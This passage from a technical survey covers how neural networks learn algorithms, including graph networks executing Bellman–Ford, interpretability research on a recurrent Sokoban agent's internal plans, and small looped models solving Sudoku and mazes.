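h(v) = σ( q · min over u of σ( a·d(u) + b·w(u,v) + c ) + e )

The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. For non-negative distances, the network's update is exactly a Bellman–Ford step when q, a and b are positive, qa = qb = 1, qc + e = 0, and σ's cut-off at zero does not interfere. The training set consists of eight paths, each with one or two edges. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these paths, then its output on any graph differs from the correct value by at most ε times that value, plus ε. Each σ either passes its input through or returns zero, so the network can behave in only a few linear ways, and the eight paths rule out the wrong ones.

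The main theorem covers larger networks that learn K steps of Bellman–Ford. It adds a penalty to the training loss for every weight that is not zero:

loss = average error + η × (number of nonzero weights)

The proof first shows that a network with L layers, whose modules have m layers each, can carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford using only mL + mK + K nonzero weights. For two steps in two layers with two-layer modules, that is ten weights. Some of the training graphs cannot be fitted accurately with fewer. A network near the minimum loss therefore has no spare nonzero weights, and the remaining training graphs force the ones it has towards the values that the algorithm requires.

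In practice, Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero weights, because gradient descent can reduce the sum. They trained a network to compute two steps of the algorithm and applied it three times in a row to compute six. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, its average relative error was 0.35% after one application and 0.41% after three. Without the penalty, the small error after one application grew with repetition, from 1.8% to 9.5%.

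The guarantee depends on a built-in minimum, specially chosen training graphs and correct K-step distances as labels. As Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, it also assumes that training reaches a low loss, without showing that it will. They train many small networks on the individual instructions that a node has to follow, then use the average of these networks as the update rule. They prove that this can execute breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford without error, with high probability, on graphs where no node has too many neighbours. But the proof assumes infinitely wide networks, and the method needs so many networks that the experiments cover only message flooding, in which nodes pass a message on to their neighbours.

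*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to a broad class of algorithms, including others based on dynamic programming. It gives conditions under which a network trained on finitely many examples generalizes to inputs of any size, and identifies algorithms that standard message passing cannot learn.

### Errors on larger graphs

The strongest evidence against the claim that these networks learn algorithms is that their accuracy falls as graphs get larger. Even with supervision at every step, the network of Veličković and colleagues identified 97% of predecessors correctly on 20-node graphs but only 68% on 1,500-node graphs. DT-Net stayed much more accurate on large tree mazes, but these can be solved by dead-end filling, which doesn't require comparing distances that may be nearly equal or carrying them accurately through many rounds.

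Mohsenvand distinguishes three causes of such failures in networks that use attention, which combines candidates in proportion to their scores. As the input grows, more candidates share the weight, so the best one counts for less. The gaps between the candidates' scores also shrink, until small errors can reverse their order. In looped networks, errors in the state accumulate from one iteration to the next.

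A network whose accuracy falls on larger inputs may still have learned the right rule for comparing items, as an experiment by Mohsenvand shows. The network was trained to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16. When it counted rivals approximately, it was right on only 42% of sets with 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand made the count exact without changing the trained weights, accuracy was at least 99.96%.

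Discrete states are a common remedy for accumulating errors. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues round each node's output to zeros and ones before sending messages. When they left out the rounding, accuracy fell as the graphs grew. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes a method by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova that gives nodes discrete states and handles numbers such as distances separately. The method achieves perfect scores on several graph algorithms on inputs larger than those in training.

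Discrete states also make proofs about trained networks possible. Mohsenvand trained small pair networks to work out who is whose ancestor from a list of family relations. Each network amounts to a finite table, so a finite check can show whether it is correct for lists of any length. All 23 networks that had learned the task passed this check, which proves them correct provided that the relations contain no cycles and the network receives them correctly. No comparable proof exists for DT-Net.

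### Dependence on hints

Networks have often needed a great deal of help to reach perfect scores. The discrete method of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova feeds in the true states of the algorithm throughout training. Mohsenvand notes that without these hints, its version of breadth-first search labels only 79% of nodes correctly on 64-node graphs. A network that needs every step of a known algorithm to learn it is of limited use for finding new ones. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) adds that the method transfers poorly to optimization problems where only approximate answers are practical.

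Recent results weaken this objection. Yu and colleagues found that removing hints improved FloydNet on most tasks, and that networks trained without hints generally did better on inputs of up to 256 items. Mohsenvand's scores show that hints are no longer necessary for the best average. A hint describes one way of carrying out an algorithm, often one step at a time, but a network that updates everything in parallel may be able to reach the answer in fewer steps.

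Training without hints makes it harder to say which algorithm a network has learned. Yu and colleagues examined FloydNet on the task of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Its layer-by-layer predictions resembled the steps of the standard algorithm, but they caution that this resemblance does not prove the network executes it.

### Algorithms that do not parallelize

Message passing updates all nodes at once, which suits Bellman–Ford, but other algorithms, such as Prim's, change one node at a time. Prim's algorithm builds the tree of lowest total weight that connects all the nodes by repeatedly adding the lowest-weight edge between the connected part and the rest. On 100-node graphs, the network of Veličković and colleagues chose the correct next node only 41% of the time. It still gave 90% of nodes the correct predecessor, since adding nodes in different orders can produce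 the same tree. Without training on the steps, it gave only 24% of nodes the correct predecessor, so this training helped much more than it did with Bellman–Ford.

Depth-first search is harder still. It follows one branch as far as possible before backing up, so the next node to visit depends on the whole history of the search, and an early mistake can change everything that follows. This helps explain the low scores of both networks in the equilibrium study.

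One response is to choose problems and algorithms that suit the network. The textbook method for finding strongly connected components, the groups of nodes that can all reach one another, relies on depth-first search. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that networks may need a parallel algorithm or a different task description instead. Better hints can also help. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* describes a network that labels every node correctly in depth-first search after training with extra hints that reverse the algorithm's pointers.

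Mohsenvand's network solved depth-first search on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes without hints. It rebuilds its state at each iteration from the input and a set of exact yes-or-no comparisons, so small numerical errors cannot accumulate. But the number of iterations still has to grow with the size of the graph, because the network has learned to carry out a sequential procedure.

Some problems cannot be solved by running more iterations. After training on graphs of at most 32 nodes, Mohsenvand's pair network correctly decided for every 500-node test graph whether two colours are enough to colour it so that no neighbours match. But on systems of parity equations, which fix whether the sum of three bits is odd or even, its answers did not depend on whether a solution existed. This is because, by a theorem, comparing pairs of variables through a third gives exactly the same information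 for some unsolvable systems as for solvable ones, however often the comparison is repeated.

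## Sokoban: plans extended square by square inside an agent

Researchers chose the algorithms that the graph networks learned, but a network trained to play the box-pushing game Sokoban learned its own method from rewards alone. Researchers at FAR.AI have since traced much of that method to individual weights.

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and one target per box. The player moves one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. Mistakes are often permanent because, as *PACE* (2026) explains, the player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner can never leave it. A box against a long straight wall can only slide along the wall. If that wall has no target beside it, the level is lost, even though the player can still move.

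Sokoban, like chess, has far too many positions for each to have its own cell. Four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 38 million ways on an open 8 × 8 board. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### A repeated network trained on rewards

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). Its block has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers per square and updates them with 3 × 3 filters and learned gates. The block runs three times per move, and each run is called a tick. The state carries over from one move to the next, and every layer receives the current board at every tick, as in recall. One nonlocal connection feeds averages and maxima over the whole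 board back into every square. After the last tick, a fully connected part turns the state into a choice of move and an estimate of future reward.

Training was model-free, meaning that the network had no built-in simulator of the game and no search program. The network played levels with four boxes, and training adjusted its weights according to the rewards. In the version that FAR.AI trained, the network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

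After a billion moves of training, Guez and colleagues' network, the DRC, solved 99% of new levels from the ordinary set. A large feed-forward network solved 96%. An adapted value iteration network solved only 56%, although value iteration networks solved 97% of plain navigation tasks in the same study. On levels with seven boxes, more than in training, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5%.

Guez and colleagues then gave the trained network thinking steps, during which its moves have no effect on the board. Adding up to ten of these steps at the start raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They deliberately judged planning by an agent's behaviour, specifically whether it handles new situations, learns from limited data and benefits from extra time. Those tests can't distinguish a planner from a network with very good heuristics that also take time to compute.

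### Reading plans from the hidden state

Two groups looked for plans inside networks of this design: Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Both used probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict a label from a network's internal numbers. For each square, the most informative label gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. A similar label covers the agent's own movements. Both labels depend on what the agent does later in the level, so a probe can predict them well only if the network's state contains information about future moves.

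Bush and colleagues used probes with just 160 weights to read the network's state at a single square. These probes did far better than probes of the same size that read the board directly. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network evidently stores its plan for a square at that square. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

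The plan also improves with each tick. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves, the probes' predictions grew more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. Pictures of these plans show several routes growing at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but doing so would have blocked its way round the box. A few ticks later, it had replaced this plan with a longer route that avoids the corridor.

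A network can store a plan without repetition. Taufeeque and colleagues could also read box moves from a feed-forward network that computes everything afresh at each move. Its plan formed over successive layers but did not improve with more moves, whereas the recurrent network can keep working on the same plan from one move to the next.

### Editing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the network's state. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

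Edits to the agent's route succeeded in 90% to 99% of runs, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of runs in the first, second and third layers, compared with 32%, 31% and 4% for random vectors.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, trying to change individual moves in about 24,000 situations. The table gives each probe's F1 score and the success rate of edits. The F1 score combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In the last column, an attempt counts as a success if any of the possible alternatives worked.

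| Probe | F1 score | Edits, average | Edits, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box average is low partly because the network usually did not follow edits that would have caused an obvious deadlock. The agent probe did much worse here than in Bush and colleagues' tests, probably because their levels let the agent walk a long way without pushing a box. While the agent is pushing a box, the box plan determines where it has to go.

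When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it instead. Like the maze networks with recall, it can recover from a disturbed state.

### Idle moves as thinking time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), FAR.AI's plain-language account, compares this to "buying time". The agent loses 0.1 points per step, or 0.4 for a four-step circle, but pushing a box too early can forfeit the 10 points for finishing.

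Taufeeque and colleagues report several findings that support this explanation. Most circles begin within the first five moves, when the plan is least complete. The box probe's F1 score averaged 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at the same point in levels where the agent was not circling. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and 0.60 outside them.

Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so, while the total time spent idling stayed roughly constant.

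The network solved some levels only when given extra time, in the form of six thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four moves too early. However, a probe for whether the agent was circling scored only 31%, so the network may have no internal signal for circling. Training could have produced the circling just by making pushes unlikely until the plan is strong enough.

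### Channels that store moves by direction

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined how the weights build the plan. The revised paper appeared at ICLR as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). The study grew out of work that began with the maze network's dead-end filling.

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken over the whole board. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and many have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Taufeeque and colleagues found 20 channels for box moves, 10 for agent moves and 29 that combine directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, eight mark targets and other objects, eight pick out the next move, and 21 have no clear label.

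Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network keeps these moves separate using short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels, which cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel stores the later move. The short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel until the first push is over, and then the later move passes into the short-term "down" channel.

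To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced their contents with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone. This cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels directly to change the next move. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases and edits to the agent channels in 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. They suggest that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

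### Extending a path by one square

The encoder, made up of the layers that first process the board, starts the path by producing activity at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Filters between the path channels then lengthen it. A forward filter copies a high "box right" value to the next square on the right, because a push to the right moves the box there. A backward filter copies the value to the left, because a box that must leave a square going right could have arrived there by another push to the right. Other filters add turns by passing activity between channels for different directions.

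In this simplified example, the box starts on the leftmost arrow, T marks the target, and each arrow shows the direction in which the agent plans to push a box on that square.

```
Start            1 extension      2 extensions
. . . . . .      . . . . . .      . . . . . .
. > . . . .      . > > . . v      . > > > > v
# # # # # v      # # # # # v      # # # # # v
# # # # # T      # # # # # T      # # # # # T
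```

After two extensions, the part growing from the box meets the part growing from the target, completing the route of six pushes. In the real network, the arrows are numbers of varying strength, and each layer has its own version of the plan. Signals from the board stop the extension at obstacles and targets.

These filters encode where a push leaves a box, so they amount to a partial model of the game. In a 20 × 20 level, paths extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four moves. With nine layers per move, information could have travelled 36 squares in that time.

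The agent channels then copy the box route, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand. To push a box down, for example, the agent must be directly above it. The same kind of extension connects the agent to the box. Four other channels isolate the move planned for the agent's current square, and four more spread that move over the whole board for the final choice. After the agent moves, the new board produces a signal that erases the completed step from the plan.

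### Dropping one route and choosing another

When a path runs into a wall, its activity there can become negative. The extension filters carry negative values as well as positive ones, so the weakening spreads back along the path, much like the negative paint in the maze network.

In one 20 × 20 test level, the path growing backwards from the target reached a fork. The filters for straight extension are stronger than those for turns, so the path continued straight, turned at a wall and ended at another wall. Negative activity then spread back to the fork and weakened the first branch, which allowed the second branch to grow until it met the path from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the first branch and planned a route through the wall.

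They repeated this test on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan faded sharply next to a square with negative activity. Making the negative value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also help the agent choose between routes and avoid deadlocks, which may explain the lower figure.

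When two routes remain open, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square. The strongest direction suppresses the others, so a small initial difference becomes a clear choice. In a level with two equally good routes, one route normally became inactive within two moves. After Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

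The preference for short routes comes mainly from timing. Activity takes longer to connect a long route, so a shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one, because extending in a straight line made its activity stronger. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. The total number of pushes did not determine the choice in either case.

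Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also developed short-term channels, long-term channels and extension filters. Most showed the same inhibition between directions. In the main network, this inhibition appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training moves.

### Plans that fade on large levels

The final fully connected part of the network accepts only boards of the training size, 10 × 10 including the outer walls. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small readout that works at any size, without retraining the rest of the network. The modified network solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels that were larger than 10 in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that fit within the original size. But it solved a simple level with one long zigzag corridor only up to 15 × 15, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

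The network failed because activity in its path channels decayed as a path grew. On a 40 × 40 level, a path could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained on small boards, which never required longer paths. Multiplying the weights that pass the state between layers and ticks by 1.2 allowed it to solve the 40 × 40 level, and zigzags up to 25 × 25. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere became chaotic, so 1.2 is probably correct.

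A toy calculation shows why the range of useful factors is narrow. If each extension multiplies a path's activity by 0.8, only 3.5% of it remains after 15 squares. A factor of 1.2 raises the multiplier to 0.96, which leaves 54%, but a factor of 1.4 raises it to 1.12, and the activity grows more than fivefold. The real network's values can only grow so large, but the same trade-off applies to it as to the constrained networks of Bear and colleagues.

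The repair is also good evidence for the account of the mechanism. The account predicted which weights were too weak, and strengthening them restored the missing part of the plan. Scaling all the weights, or only the filters of the path channels, worked less well.

### Alternatives, scores and selection

Each part of a search has some counterpart in the network, but none has the form it takes in a standard search program.

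| Part of a search | In the network | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Generating alternatives | The encoder starts paths, and extension filters lengthen and branch them | The full board position that each sequence of pushes would produce |
| Scoring them | The strength of path activity, which walls reduce | A penalty for length, or a separate score for each complete plan |
| Selecting | Inhibition between directions on the same square | A known way of comparing plans for the whole level |

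The evidence for search is fairly strong for the route of a single box. The network builds competing routes, weakens those that fail and keeps one of the others. Experiments have disrupted the weakening and the selection separately. The evidence is weakest for scoring. Choosing whichever route connects first resembles a flood, but this network can abandon a branch and return to an earlier fork, while a flood never withdraws a tag.

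There is much less evidence for plans involving several boxes. The network treats each box separately, although solving a level depends on which box goes to which target and in what order. Bush and colleagues show plans in which boxes swap targets, so the network does some coordination, but nobody has found the weights responsible. In one simple level, the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

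*Train An Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) describes a Sokoban agent that searches more explicitly than the DRC. It writes out a whole plan, predicts the resulting positions and judges whether the plan succeeds. After reinforcement learning, it wrote a second plan only when it had predicted that the first would fail. Its plans and its judgments of them are separate and readable, while in the DRC the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score.

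FAR.AI's assessment has changed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used nearly the same three-part definition of search and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not meet it. They found no sign of separate values for competing plans, and the number of thinking steps the network needed for a level did not correspond to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, had to do on it. Yet the forum version of *Pacing Outside the Box* already called the network a mesa-optimizer.

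The later paper says that it settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, citing the planning process and the path activity, which it treats as a learned value function. It acknowledges that this activity leaves out the penalty for each move, which is part of the training reward. The slides for Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' ICLR talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe the finding more cautiously as "sort of a value function". The published title also drops the words "search" and "value function". The mechanism is much better established than the label, which depends on whether a strength that spreads along a path counts as an evaluation of that path.

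The explanation is also incomplete, and it covers only one architecture playing Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested how much of the earlier probing work AI systems could repeat. They gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but no access to the web or to the original findings. Chung also co-wrote the original study. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 75.8% of the original findings, compared with 6% to 19% for other AI research systems. The original paper had been public since 2025, so the models may have encountered it in training.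 The teams did best at finding what the network represents and worse at editing its plans, and they did not recover the finding that plans grow from both ends.

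## Small looped models on Sudoku and mazes, and an 18-parameter rule that matches them

In 2025, two small looped models became well known for solving hard Sudokus and large mazes after training on only 1,000 examples of each. They use attention, which can connect any two cells in a single layer, so their updates need not be local and are harder to follow than those of the Sokoban network. That network uses small filters, so researchers could follow its plans from one square to the next.

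### Looping over attention

The earlier of the two, HRM, comes from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025). It has 27 million weights and keeps two states for every cell of the puzzle, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H. A separate four-layer transformer updates each of them:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), twice

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Here x is the puzzle, which enters every low-level update, as in recall. HRM runs this sequence twice and then reads an answer from z_H. The whole pass, called a segment, amounts to 24 layers. After each segment, a small extra output determines whether to stop. The limit is 16 segments, or 384 layers.

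Training scores the answer after every segment and cuts off the gradients between segments. The model therefore learns to improve whatever state a segment starts from, much as in progressive loss. Even within a segment, gradients flow only through the last update of each state. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming that the state settles at a fixed point.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplified the design. ARC Prize, which runs an abstract reasoning competition, describes TRM as a single network of about 7 million weights with one state for the answer and another for intermediate work.

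### Three tests and the best scores

Sudoku-Extreme contains 9 × 9 Sudokus that require trial and error as well as deduction. A standard solver backs up from a wrong guess an average of 22 times per puzzle. The test set has 422,786 puzzles, and an answer counts as correct only if all 81 cells are right.

Maze-Hard has 1,000 test mazes of 30 × 30 cells with loops, and the model has to mark a shortest path. Only one reference path per maze counts as correct. Hoover and colleagues found at least 512 shortest paths in every training maze they examined. A model that picked one at random would match the reference in at most one maze in 512, so a high score also requires learning which of the equally short paths the reference solver returns.

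The mazes in Maze-Unique are the same size as those in Maze-Hard but have only one path between the endpoints. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers Maze-Unique because an answer is then a valid shortest path only if it exactly matches the reference solution.

| Test | HRM | TRM | Best later looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 54.6% | 85.7% | 99.87% |
| Maze-Unique | 40.0% | 92.2% | 99.23% |
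| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 85.3% | 93.1% |

The first two rows come from Hoover and colleagues, who trained each model three times. The best model in both is their reimplementation of the network from *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*. The Maze-Hard row gives published scores, which Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) collect in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. The model that scored 93.1% has 27 million weights, and a 7-million-weight version of it scored only 46.7%.

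TRM's Sudoku score is for a version without attention. The version with attention scored 74.7%.

HRM's 40.0% on Maze-Unique is an average with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, and Hoover and colleagues trained the model with settings meant for Maze-Hard. Another looped model solved 100%, 99.6% and 0% of Maze-Unique in three runs with the same settings. As with the older recurrent networks, a single training run is weak evidence of how well a design works.

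### What the loop contributes

Wang and colleagues credited HRM's success to its two levels, which they modelled on slow and fast processes in the brain. In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested this on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles where the solver must infer a transformation from a few examples. An ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, trained in the same way, came within about five percentage points of HRM.

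Repeating the segment mattered much more. Allowing two segments in training instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled the score. On this benchmark, the loop helped more by training the block better than by adding computation on a new puzzle. When ARC Prize took a model trained with up to 16 segments and ran it for only one, it still beat a model trained with one segment by more than 15 points. Running it for longer added less.

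The result may not carry over to Sudoku and mazes. On ARC-AGI, HRM receives an identifier for each task and cannot attempt a task whose identifier was not in its training data. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly stores solutions to particular tasks in its weights.

Extra passes at test time clearly help on Sudoku. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, September 2026) compared HRM with transformers of similar size. A transformer that used one pass never solved more than 0.4% of 500 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. One that repeatedly updated a single state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. The recurrent transformer's score ranged from 25% to 51% between checkpoints, so its small lead is weak evidence that it is better than HRM, but HRM's two-level structure is evidently unnecessary.

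### Sudden answers and false fixed points

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM reaches its Sudoku answers. The error averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly with each segment. On a single puzzle, the error usually drops quickly at first, then stays almost level for many segments. After that, it either disappears within a segment or two or never disappears.

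The plateaus often occur near false fixed points, where the state settles on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu started HRM from many states around one true and one false fixed point. States nearer the true one reached the solution in one or two segments, while the others stayed near the false one for a long time or permanently.

Ren and Liu also counted how often a digit repeats in a row, column or box of the current answer. The false fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. From there to the solution, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. This would fit a procedure that reduces conflicts and gets stuck, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises the count.

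HRM sometimes failed on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Its training set contained only very hard puzzles, so it had little practice with nearly finished ones. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Larger gains came from repeated attempts. Renaming the digits of a Sudoku doesn't change the puzzle, but it gives HRM a new input. Voting over nine renamed versions raised the original model's score to 73.2%, and voting instead over ten checkpoints from one training run raised it to 64.2%. All three changes together gave 96.9%.

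Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing instead of reasoning, partly because they expect reasoning to benefit less from repeated attempts. This argument is weak because many ordinary search programs also get stuck near bad solutions and benefit from restarting somewhere else. The experiments do show that HRM cannot reliably leave a false fixed point.

### Keeping a finished answer

TRM can also lose correct answers. Li and colleagues ran it for 72 updates on Sudoku-Extreme and looked at puzzles that it had solved in the first half of the run. Thirty-six updates after first solving them, it had lost 19.7% of the solutions. They replaced TRM's rule for passing on its state with

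h ← h + γ(z − h),

where h is the old state, z is the block's new output and γ is between 0 and 1. This is the weighted average that Bear and colleagues used, except that γ now changes at every step, depending on how highly a learned score rates the new output compared with earlier ones. After a puzzle is solved, γ becomes small and the state almost stops changing. The new model lost none of the same solutions and scored 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme. On Maze-Hard it gained only about two points over TRM.

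*Thinking with Looped Flows* (Suleymanzade, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability to the cut gradients, which give early updates no training signal from later ones. Its method gives the model a noisy copy of the solution at each training step and reduces the noise from one step to the next, so that neighbouring steps have related tasks. With TRM's architecture, this raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 44.6% to 58.8%.

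### Mazes almost at once, Sudoku gradually

HRM improves more abruptly on mazes than on Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang ran it on 300 Maze-Hard mazes and checked after each segment whether its answer contained a valid path, meaning an unbranched route from start to goal that avoids walls. The share of answers with a valid path rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. On Sudoku, the number of wrong cells fell gradually over all 16 segments.

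Two segments are 48 layers, while cells in mazes of this kind can be up to 152 moves from the goal. A rule that moved information one cell per layer could not cover that distance in 48 layers. HRM therefore probably uses attention to connect distant parts of a maze, though nobody has shown how.

Finding a valid path is also easier than reproducing the benchmark's reference path. HRM matches the reference in 74.5% of mazes, so in nearly a fifth of them it seems to find a valid path that is either longer than necessary or a different shortest path.

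Interventions on the model's states provide further evidence that the two tasks differ. When Rodrigues and Kang froze the high-level state early in a Sudoku run, the share of correct cells fell by 9.1 percentage points, whereas freezing it at step 4 lowered it by only 2.0. On mazes, freezing either state had little effect because the route was already mostly complete. But replacing the low-level state with one from another maze at step 4 or later reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the high-level state in the same way had almost no effect until the last step.

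Rodrigues and Kang describe the Sudoku process as refinement, while Ren and Liu saw sudden jumps. Both descriptions can be true, because the September study mostly reports averages, and an average over hundreds of puzzles that each jump at a different time rises smoothly.

Neither study recovered a rule. Simple classifiers predicted facts such as rule violations from HRM's state with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions they used changed HRM's answers no more than removing random directions. Rodrigues and Kang then broke the state into thousands of learned features. Removing the 50 most active features did no more harm than removing 50 at random. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing a readable plan often changed the agent's moves.

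### Longer deductions, longer runs

A Sudoku solver that works by deduction should take longer when each deduction depends on the one before. Suppose one cell in a row must be 3, a second can be 2 or 3, and a third can be 1 or 2. The first cell makes the second a 2, which makes the third a 1. If each iteration fills in every cell that is currently certain, the third cell is filled in on the third iteration, no matter how far information can travel in one iteration.

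*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) gives some evidence of this pattern. Its network is a loop of layers that settles by reducing the mismatch between neighbouring layers. On a separate collection of hard Sudokus, harder puzzles took more settling steps, sometimes more than the network had used in training. A version that settles several times, each time starting from its previous answer, solved 99.3% of the puzzles, while a model ten times larger that settled only once solved 97%.

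The evidence concerns puzzle difficulty and does not directly measure the length of deductions. A hard puzzle may take longer because it needs a longer chain of deductions, or because the solver makes more wrong guesses. Some models do not take longer on harder puzzles. In a comparison by Hoover and colleagues, one looped model that can stop early used nearly the same amount of computation on easy and hard Sudokus.

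Route length gives a clearer measure in mazes. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a recurrent network whose attention traces a path through a 39 × 39 maze. The network solved 62% of its test mazes on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points between training runs.

### An energy with 18 numbers

In November 2026, Hoover and colleagues showed that solving Maze-Unique requires very little of this machinery. Their model, CRAM (Compact Reasoning Associative Memory), gives every possible answer a number called its energy and changes the answer one cell at a time. Its energy function is a trainable version of those that John Hopfield and David Tank designed by hand in the 1980s.

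In a maze, each cell of the answer is either on, meaning part of the path, or off. The energy is

E = sum of K(xᵢ, xⱼ) over neighbouring pairs + sum of B(xᵢ) over cells,

where xᵢ is the setting of cell i. K depends on the direction from one cell to the other and covers all eight surrounding cells. Opposite directions describe the same pair, so K needs only four tables of four costs. B adds one cost for on and one for off, which makes 18 learned numbers.

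Training never runs the search. It takes a solved maze y, flips one cell i at a time and adds up the loss

log(1 + exp(E(y) − E(y with cell i flipped))).

The loss is small when the solved maze has a much lower energy than the same maze with one cell changed. In a tree maze, a cell on the route has two neighbours on the route, whereas an open cell off the route has at most one. A rule that keeps a cell on the route only if at least two of its neighbours are on the route therefore satisfies all these comparisons.

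To solve a new maze, CRAM switches off all the walls, fixes the start and goal on, and begins with every other open cell on. It then repeatedly picks a random cell that would have a lower penalty in the other setting and switches it, until no such cell remains. Hoover and colleagues found that each move switches off one dead-end cell, which makes the process dead-end filling done one cell at a time instead of in simultaneous rounds. CRAM solved all 1,000 test mazes in at most 290 moves each.

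### The energy by hand

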